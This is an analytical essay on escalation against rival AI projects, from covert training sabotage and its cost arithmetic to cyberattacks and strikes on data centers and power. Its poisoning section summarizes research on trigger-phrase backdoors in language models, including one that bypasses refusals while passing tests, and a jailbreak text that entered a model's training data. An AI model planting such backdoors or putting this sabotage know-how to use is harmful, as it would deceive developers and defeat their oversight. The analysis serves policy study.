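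A defective chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error or stopping the run, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. It also reports simulations of such faults in 7,664 small training runs. Training withstood rare errors, but errors in certain parts of the chip, or in certain number formats, could make it collapse even at moderate rates.

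Other faults only slow training down. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster by Lablup, which makes software for managing such systems, describes servers that slowed without necessarily producing an error code. Operators noticed only when they compared speeds across training sessions. The study also cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, in which 59% of large training jobs were affected by slow machines and finished about 35% late on average. An attacker who slowed a few servers would add to a problem that engineers already expect.

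Hendrycks and colleagues argue, with some justification, that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide many cyberattacks. But developers can predict more than this suggests. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had used much smaller runs to accurately forecast GPT-4's final error rate at predicting text, although particular skills were harder to forecast. Developers would therefore have reason to question a large shortfall.

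Meta's engineers also seem to find a cause for most interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions to the job on 32,000 chips, and only seven have an unknown cause. But a label such as "faulty memory" only identifies the part that failed, and someone could have made it fail. The records show that engineers can find a broken part quickly, but not that they would recognize sabotage.

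### How much time extra failures would cost

A standard approximation gives the time a project loses to failures. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every T minutes, each save stops work for d minutes, and a failure occurs every M minutes on average. Saving takes up a share d/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so a further share T/(2M) is lost. More frequent saving raises the first share and lowers the second. The total is smallest when T is the square root of 2dM, and the share lost is then the square root of 2d/M. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *GoCkpt*, with an extra term for restarting.

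For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, M, was about 186 minutes. Assuming each save stops work for one minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and the project loses about 10% of its time. If an attacker caused four times as many failures, M would fall to about 46 minutes and the loss would rise to about 21%. The loss only doubles because the project responds by saving more often, which makes the loss grow with the square root of the failure rate. The 54-day run would then take about 61 days.

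That figure is based on the loss as a share of total time, as in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). Zhang and colleagues compare the loss with useful time instead, which would make the delay about five days.

Neither figure includes the time it takes to restart after a failure. Total restart time grows in proportion to the number of failures, so it matters more as an attack causes more of them. If each restart took five minutes, four times as many failures would lengthen the run by about two weeks instead of one.

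This kind of covert sabotage therefore causes little delay for the attention it attracts. To delay the run by a week or two, the attacker has to cause more than 1,200 extra failures, so the victim's engineers see about 31 a day instead of eight. By a rough calculation, doubling the length of the run would take a failure every seven minutes, too often for anyone to blame on bad luck. A short delay could still matter in a close race, especially during an intelligence recursion.

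The largest runs have much less time to spare. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 chips can take 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 44% of the time for training. If failures became four times as frequent, the next would occur after 4.5 minutes, before the restart had finished, and the job would barely advance. Meta's method restarts only the group of chips that contains the fault while the others keep training, which cuts the pause to about three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. By the same simple arithmetic, about a third of the time would remain useful even with four times as many failures. Meta developed the method for ordinary faults, but it would also limit the damage from this type of sabotage.

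### Poisoned training data

Developers train their models partly on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to corrupt the data without breaking into anything. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest experiment on such poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish only after a trigger phrase.

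Souly and colleagues showed that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. In their tests, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked for every size of model and made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean an impractical number of documents for a large model.

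The study does not show that 250 documents could degrade a frontier model's overall performance. The backdoor was designed to leave the model working normally unless someone used the trigger, so a developer could go on using the model for research. A few hundred bad documents would probably make little difference to a model's general ability, which comes from the whole body of training text.

The models in the poisoning study were also small by current standards. Salpekar and colleagues mention one with two trillion parameters, about 150 times as many as the largest in the study. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more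 complicated behaviors would require more poisoned documents.

Banerjee and Aarne report a case from outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The text later entered the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model and let users get around its safeguards. But they stress that such an attacker has little control, since a developer's filters may discard the text or the model may not learn what the attacker intended. A state that poisoned the public web would also risk poisoning its own companies' models, which learn from much of the same text.

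### Stuxnet and the limits of staying hidden

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Ralph Langner, a security consultant who analyzed the code, argued in 2013 that its makers could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually so that Iranian engineers would blame their own equipment. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran later enriched more uranium than before.

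The attackers who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges had to keep the damage small enough to pass for ordinary breakdowns, which also kept it small enough for Iran to recover from. An attacker on a training run faces a worse version of this problem, because a project can resume a spoiled run from a good checkpoint, while a broken centrifuge is permanently lost.

Fast16, an older malware, is closer to what an attacker might do to an AI project. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, reports that the security company SentinelOne has traced its use to 2005. It spread between computers and quietly changed the results of high-precision calculation software. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran. The altered results could have caused anything from faulty research to equipment failure. Researchers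 explained how it worked only about two decades later, so corrupted calculations can evidently escape public notice for a long time. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much the operation achieved.

Repeated sabotage may also get harder over time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, ask whether the available methods could run out as both sides strengthen their defenses. They add that large training runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, while small amounts of further training on an existing model could advance before a rival noticed. If a recursion relied mainly on short runs, an attacker would have less time to interfere with each one.

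### When a damaged model still works

Sabotage meant to weaken a rival's model might instead make it dangerous. The developer would probably discard or retrain a model that did badly on tests, so the damaged models most likely to reach users are those whose faults the tests miss.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one trained without the poisoned examples, so its developer could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

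Accidental damage could be just as uneven. An attacker who corrupts a calculation or a batch of data cannot be sure that the model will lose its research skill before it loses its reluctance to deceive people or its willingness to accept correction. No experiment described here shows that clumsy sabotage erodes a frontier model's safety first, but an attacker would have few ways to rule it out. An attacker who acts out of fear that a rival will lose control of an AI system could therefore make that loss of control more likely.

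Covert damage would be more serious if AI models were used to build their successors, because a flaw in one model could affect the code, data and tests used for the next. By the time anyone found the flaw, the original model might no longer be in use.

### Late discovery and false alarms

A victim may discover covert sabotage long after it starts, and then discover all of it at once. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives poisoning the training data for an American coding model in 2028 so that the model adds subtle security flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months after the model's release. By then the model has written nearly all new code, so banks, contractors and government agencies have to treat all software they have updated since the release as suspect.

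An AI laboratory could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Every checkpoint saved after the tampering started may be damaged, so the engineers have to work out when it started. If they can't, they may have to discard months of sound work along with the damaged checkpoints. An attack that did little technical harm could therefore still cause a long delay, though the attacker could not plan how long it would last.

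Delayed discovery also undermines the case for escalating gradually. A state cannot take a hidden attack as a warning while it believes its servers are faulty. When it discovers the sabotage, its leaders may learn of several months of hostile acts at once, perhaps during an unrelated crisis, and respond to all of them together.

Ordinary faults can also be mistaken for sabotage. In the Meta job on 32,000 chips, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but individual investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, which a security official expecting an attack could easily find suspicious.

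Lablup describes an even less obvious fault, a storage bottleneck that slowed a cluster of 60 servers but didn't appear in tests on two to four servers. Five organizations had to share their monitoring data to find the cause. A secret government project might not be able to involve its suppliers so freely, and so might be unable to explain a similar slowdown when a rival had publicly listed covert sabotage among its options. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could also imitate another country's coding style, so evidence of a real attack might point to the wrong state.

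Engineers can reduce the danger by running the same calculation on many machines and comparing the results, as Meta now does. This can show that a server is producing wrong answers, but finding out why may take further investigation. Political leaders would have to be willing to wait for that investigation, even if the failures were causing them to lose a lead they thought vital to their security.

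## Open cyberattacks on data centers and power supply

An attacker who wants to stop an AI project for more than a week or two will probably have to do damage that nobody could mistake for ordinary faults. Hendrycks and colleagues put open cyberattacks on the third rung of their escalation ladder, and they want states to get better at them so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

### What changes once people can see the attack

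Leaders who know that someone has switched off their largest data center can take it as a warning, but they cannot tell from the outage alone what the attacker wants. The attacker has to state its demand separately, and may have to admit responsibility to do so.

The public can also see the attack. Customers lose service, the company has to explain why, and politicians ask how the government will respond. A government can keep quiet about a spy it catches, but it has less choice when an attack is this visible. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, the Albanian government considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause and quickly expelled Iran's diplomats, as Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* recounts.

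An open cyberattack also uses up the access it depended on. A state can fire the same kind of missile twice, but after a cyberattack the victim's engineers look for the way in, close it and check their other sites for the same weakness. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, points out that a state cannot safely demonstrate a cyber weapon in advance either, because that prompts the same repairs. The attacker may also lose a source of intelligence that took years to acquire, just when it needs to know whether the project has recovered.

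### Disruption, deletion and physical damage

Some attacks interrupt an AI project without damaging its equipment. If the cooling fails, for example, AI chips normally shut down before they overheat, and the project can resume from its last checkpoint when the cooling comes back. The delay lasts about as long as the repair.

Deleted code or data can take longer to restore, though the model itself is fairly easy to protect. At two bytes per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model's weights take up about four terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, so a developer can keep a copy offline. Engineers would spend more time rebuilding the software that runs the cluster and checking that the intruder had left nothing behind. In December 2023, Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, and the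 company needed about a week to restore it fully.

In November 2026, an attack erased cloud data at Beget, a large Russian web host. *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company lost one of its two kinds of server backup and had to inspect more than 1,000 servers by hand. Cyberattacks and drone strikes on Russian digital infrastructure have increased, but that does not show that a state attacked Beget. No state is publicly known to have shut down an AI data center with a cyberattack.

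Attackers can also use control systems to make machinery damage itself, as Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. An attack that destroyed transformers could delay an AI project for months. Cyberattacks that cause physical damage are rare because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of particular machines and the devices that protect them.

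### Cutting the power

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout took place in western Ukraine on December 23, 2015. Hackers took control of the systems of three regional electricity companies and disconnected about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The companies restored power by sending workers to the substations to operate the equipment by hand, but their control systems remained impaired for months.

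In December 2016, hackers disabled a transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. The security firm Dragos later argued that they had meant to do lasting damage by disabling protective equipment before operators switched the power back on. If so, the attack largely failed. The United States and its allies blame the attack on Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

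A power outage of a few hours would do little to an AI project. Large data centers usually have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Even without them, a six-hour outage would delay a 54-day training run by only about half a percent of its length, plus the time needed to redo work since the last checkpoint. Homes, water pumps and traffic lights mostly have no backup, so an attack on a data center through the public grid would hurt its neighbors first. To stop the project, the attacker would have to keep the power off until the data center's generators ran out of fuel, and by then hospital generators would be running out too.

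Some AI developers now generate their own electricity on site. An attack on a private power plant would affect far fewer people than an attack on the public grid, but it could still disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to their own power almost at once. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. If several of the largest AI sites switched off together, they could cause a bigger disturbance.

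The most serious recent case took place in Poland on December 29, 2025, during severe winter weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyberattack response team, at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with local grid operators. The attackers also hit a plant that heats the homes of nearly 500,000 people. Neither electricity nor heat failed, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026). In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed a parallel attack that affected a steam turbine and water treatment equipment at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people.

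Investigators disagree about who attacked Poland. The security company ESET blames Sandworm, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026), while CERT Polska points to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Both attributions implicate the Russian state, so the disagreement matters little for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it matters more for working out who ordered the attacks and why. CERT Polska called the attacks a significant escalation, but Poland, a NATO member, did not respond with military force.

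### How often cyberattacks escalate

Poland's restraint was typical. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim responded with a cyber operation of its own within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and few were more severe than the original attack. Only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have won even a temporary concession, always alongside other pressure such as sanctions or negotiations.

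A later version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020. Espionage accounts for 61% of them and simple disruption for 28%, while fewer than 11% did more serious damage. Valeriano and his colleagues rated severity on a scale of one to ten, where ten means mass death. A few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher. The dataset therefore includes many cases of states tolerating minor attacks, but no case of a state responding to a catastrophic one.

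Researchers have used surveys to study attacks that have not happened. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labor market, read about an attack on American infrastructure. They varied the severity of the damage and whether it came from a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear weapon. In scenarios where a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliating with airstrikes, compared with 55% when a conventional attack killed that many and 62% when a nuclear attack did. Kreps and Schneider reported these results on the political science site Good Authority before publishing the full study in 2019.

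People evidently react to both the means of an attack and its effects. But 42% is still a lot of support for bombing another country over a cyberattack, and it could be enough for a president who wanted to retaliate. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, since none had ever done so.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans support answering a cyberattack with another cyberattack. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain who was responsible. That doubt may protect an attacker less in a conflict over AI, because many Americans would suspect China at once if someone wrecked the leading American project during a close race.

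### A wargame about overconfidence

Leaders may not think as the public does, and they usually decide in groups. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a territorial crisis with an equally strong neighbor. Some teams learned that they could hack the neighbor's nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to order a launch. Others learned that the neighbor could hack theirs. A third group faced both conditions, and a control group faced neither.

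The fear of being hacked mostly made the players more cautious, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected this fear to push states into striking first. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of two scenarios. In the harsher one, in which the neighbor invaded, 9% of teams did, and all of those teams could hack their neighbor. The rate was 21% among teams that could hack without being hacked, and 11% among teams that could hack but were also vulnerable.

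Confidence in the cyber weapon seems to have encouraged other kinds of attack. In the harsher scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbor's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 included the cyber weapon, and 19 combined it with other measures, such as airstrikes. Just over 30% of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway. Some vulnerable teams also let junior commanders or machines decide on a nuclear launch, which makes an accident more likely.

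The teams had no live opponent, so nobody had to decide how to respond to a successful hack. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately gave the players a more powerful weapon than most states could hope to have. The game is therefore better evidence of what might tempt an attacker than of how angrily a victim would react. Applied to AI, it suggests that a government confident it could black out a rival's data centers might start planning other attacks alongside the blackout.

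### Why the restraint might not last

Erica and Shawn Lonergan offer the fullest explanation of why cyber conflict has stayed limited. In a 2019 article listed by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, they argue that a state that wants to retaliate may not have suitable access to its opponent's systems ready. Even with access, the effects of a cyberattack are uncertain and usually modest, and using the access means giving up the intelligence it provides. Responding with bombs would seem excessive because the original attack probably did little harm. Their 2023 book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, adds that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down, since they may not have to respond in public.

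An attack meant to stop a vital AI project would remove several of these restraints. It would be hard to hide, so leaders would have less time to calm down. It would also have to do serious damage, because delaying the project by only a day would achieve nothing. The studies find little escalation, but the attacks they cover were mostly too weak to force a concession. An attack weak enough to carry the same low risk of escalation would probably also be too weak to stop the project.

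The victim's government may also feel that it cannot wait. A utility can recover from a six-hour power outage, but leaders whose country loses a three-month lead during an intelligence recursion may believe they will never recover it. They would then have reason to do the same damage to the rival immediately, and might use missiles if they had no cyberattack ready. The Lonergans make an exception for cyber threats to nuclear command and control, where the possible loss is so great that a state might overreact. A government that considers an AI project essential to its survival could react similarly.

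The effect of a cyber operation also depends on its timing. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) describes Jensen and Valeriano's view of cyber operations as possible "offramps" that let a leader respond to a provocation without using force. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off airstrikes, and the United States hacked Iranian military computers instead. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times, but argue that they can make an acute crisis worse.

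There is little evidence on how cyberattacks would affect a crisis between the United States and China. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that the two had not been through a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* finds no case of cyber operations in a military crisis between any two nuclear-armed peers, and no good basis for expecting such operations to calm one. Military force has occasionally followed a cyberattack between weaker opponents. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

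### What governments have threatened

Governments have reserved the right to answer a cyberattack with force, but they avoid saying when they would. The American *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011) reserved the right to use "all necessary means", including military ones. NATO's members declared at their 2014 summit in Wales that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke collective defense, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together count as an armed attack. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says the alliance does not seem to have seriously discussed where the threshold lies.

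Hendrycks and Khoja make the stronger claim that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The public record better supports the claim that they might. In 2009, General Kevin Chilton, then commander of American nuclear forces, declined to rule out any kind of response to a cyberattack. The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include a significant non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. That passage does not name cyberattacks, though a devastating one would fit the description. The 2022 review referred more narrowly to deterring a small range of "high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

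Fear of nuclear retaliation may have helped protect the American power grid, but fear of conventional bombing or a retaliatory cyberattack may have helped too. Outside a war, few states would gain anything from blacking out an American city, though a rival that feared an AI project enough might have a motive that earlier rivals lacked.

Russia's nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to an attack on state or military facilities if disabling them would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The wording is broad enough to cover cyberattacks. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and in a 2021 position paper it urged states to be cautious in applying the laws of war to cyberspace. Neither position rules out answering a cyberattack with conventional missiles.

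It is unclear whether shutting down an AI data center would meet any of these thresholds. Governments that have explained their legal views usually compare a cyberattack's effects with those of a physical attack. Blacking out a city in winter might well qualify because it could kill people. Erasing a training cluster might not kill anyone, although France has said that severe economic damage could also count. Governments have responded far less forcefully than their stated positions would allow. In August 2026, for example, the United States imposed sanctions in response to breaches of its infrastructure by hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).

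### How AI has changed attack and defense

Most research on escalation predates AI systems that can find software flaws in large numbers. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that organizations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will also double.

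Defenders are also fixing flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Smaller software makers have more trouble keeping up. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that software maintainers had fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but that were not yet marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026).

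Faster repair of software flaws makes hidden access less dependable. A state that has spent two years getting into a rival's data center could lose its access overnight to a routine update, even if nobody had noticed the intrusion. That risk gives it a reason to attack early in a crisis, as Israel did with Hezbollah's pagers when it feared discovery. But a state that can find new flaws within days has less reason to use an old one before it is ready. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly AI can turn a new flaw into reliable access to a well-guarded network, and governments are unlikely to publish what they know about that.

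AI also helps some defenders more than others. AI companies can check their own software with the strongest models and install fixes quickly. Power companies run some equipment for decades and often have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. If data centers become much harder to hack while power plants do not, attackers will have more reason to attack the power supply, where civilians would bear more of the harm.

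## Physical strikes on data centers and power plants

A government that cannot hack a rival's data centers could bomb them instead. Hendrycks and colleagues put physical strikes on the fourth rung of their escalation ladder in 2025, when there was very little precedent for them. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that studies pollution caused by war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. The trend toward such attacks is clearest in the Middle East and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

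### What a strike can destroy

A data center consists of large halls full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. An explosion wrecks the servers closest to it, and fire, smoke and water can ruin many more. In an AI data center, the chips are usually the most expensive part and among the hardest to replace. If they survive, their owner can move them to another building with enough power.

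An attacker can shut down a data center without hitting its servers. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Al Jazeera that data centers depend on constant electricity, cooling and telecommunications, so losing one of these can put an entire site out of action (*Iran threatens Gulf data centres*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

A strike cannot destroy model weights or code that the owner also keeps elsewhere, but the owner has to make those copies beforehand. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because nobody had backed them up. A strike is also unlikely to kill many researchers, who mostly work in city offices far from the chips.

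### The building or its power supply

An attacker could hit the data center itself or the substations and power plants that supply it.

| | Striking the building | Striking the power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time | One to two years for a new building, or longer if chips are scarce | Weeks for light damage, but possibly years for large transformers or turbines |
| Civilian harm | Deaths among workers and neighbors, and lost online services | On a public grid, loss of heat, water and hospital power over a wide area |
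| Reversibility | Poor, because the chips are gone | Better, because the chips survive and can restart when power returns |

Repair times for power equipment vary widely. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted electricity to avoid a blackout and finished the repairs in 27 days. An AI project that lost its only large transformers and had no spares nearby could wait much longer for replacements.

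In principle, an attacker could use a temporary power cut as a warning. NATO did something similar in Serbia in May 1999, when it short-circuited substations without destroying them. Most of the country lost power, and engineers restored much of it within about a day. The attack did not end the war, and later that month NATO attacked the grid with high explosives, which did lasting damage.

Limits on strikes against power plants can fail in practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners wanted to spare the generators in Iraq's power plants so that the country could recover quickly afterward, but aircrews hit many of them. The blackouts stopped water pumps and sewage treatment, and disease spread.

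Destroying a data center's private power plant would not affect most people outside the AI project, but it could stop the project for much longer than a blackout would, because manufacturers in 2025 were quoting waits of several years for large gas turbines. The delay could be as long as if the building had burned down, although the chips would survive. Some American data centers get power from nuclear plants, and a strike on one could also release radiation. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions generally forbids attacks on nuclear plants that could cause severe civilian losses. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not.

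### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against neighbors that host American forces. Within days, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure. It confirmed the drone strikes almost 36 hours after first reporting disruption, according to the technology news site The Stack. The Stack described the strikes as apparently the first physical attack on a major cloud company's data center.

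AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. It divides each of its regions into at least three zones of one or more data centers, so that one zone can fail without stopping the others, but two zones in the UAE failed together. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, though the bank blamed only a regional computer problem. According to 404 Media, AWS advised customers to restore their backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

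Early reports were fairly optimistic. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) found only local and limited disruption, and AWS said on March 3 that its recovery work in the UAE was making progress.

Iranian drones hit Amazon's Bahrain operation again a few weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On April 1, another strike started a fire. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises without naming the company, but a source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon, as Pattanaik (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Two days later, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted an internal Amazon message that gave no date for a return to normal. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took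 the whole region offline.

On April 30, Amazon said the UAE repairs would take several months. Its status page listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Cooling equipment had broken down, and water from fire suppression had flooded some machines. Tom's Hardware added that a chip shortage could slow the repairs and that starting them was risky while fighting might resume.

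In April, Iran also threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google and other American companies, and warned their employees to leave their workplaces. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had published lists of technology targets in March.

A June agreement to end the war collapsed within days, and heavy fighting resumed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data site in Bahrain in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction in Iran. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim at the time. Bahrain confirmed only that it had intercepted Iranian attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

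In August, CNN treated the July strike as real and cited satellite images of extensive damage (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Egypt Independent, 2026). But earlier strikes had already damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain, so some or all of the damage in the images may be older. The claims that the July missiles destroyed the site and that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahraini site in March still rest on Iran's word. Amazon reported only a nearby explosion in March. CNN also reported that the United States had attacked an Iranian data center.

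On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) explains in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup arrangements could withstand. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers were already running elsewhere, having restored backups or copied data they could still reach. AWS promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

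### Stargate UAE and Iran's October warning

Iran's attacks on Amazon also affected plans for a much larger site, a 26-square-kilometer campus for AI data centers that the UAE intended to build in Abu Dhabi with American companies. The campus would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and mapped its location, which was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location to Reuters.

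The UAE now plans to spread most of the campus across the country, according to sources cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling equipment, and defenses against drones and missiles. They may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, should go ahead on its original site with more protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how much time and money the changes would add.

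OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may be one reason, but OpenAI had also not signed in the nine months between the announcement and the first strikes.

The owners of Stargate UAE are redesigning the rest of the campus, even though Iran is not known to have hit it. This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the threat of attack forces a project to spend on protection. That spending will also make a later attack less effective.

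In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack AI sites, data centers and cables around the region if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Two Iranian security officials later told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables and would try to prevent repairs. One said Iran could destroy the cables easily, a claim nobody outside Iran has confirmed. Krieg takes Rezaei's threat seriously but thinks Iran is better able to disrupt the Gulf's digital infrastructure than to destroy it systematically.

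Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute sees the threats as a way to get Gulf governments and American executives to pressure President Trump (The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026). If Vatanka is right, Iran is threatening data centers to protect itself and does not much care what they are used to compute. In Abecassis's terms, that is deterrence by punishment, while MAIM relies mainly on denial.

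### What the Gulf case shows about AI projects

Iran did most of the confirmed damage with cheap weapons. Most estimates put the cost of an Iranian attack drone in the tens of thousands of dollars. Stargate UAE's first phase costs about $30 million per megawatt, so a $50,000 drone that destroyed one megawatt of capacity there would do damage worth 600 times its price. The UAE has modern American air defenses, but some drones still got through. A data center's usual guards, fences and cameras do not protect against drones. Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that there is not much anyone can do to harden data centers against bombs.

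Fire and water worsened the damage, and repeated attacks prolonged it. Six months after the first strikes, AWS still had no date for restoring either region. A company will hesitate to start rebuilding while another attack seems likely, so the delay a strike causes depends partly on whether the war continues.

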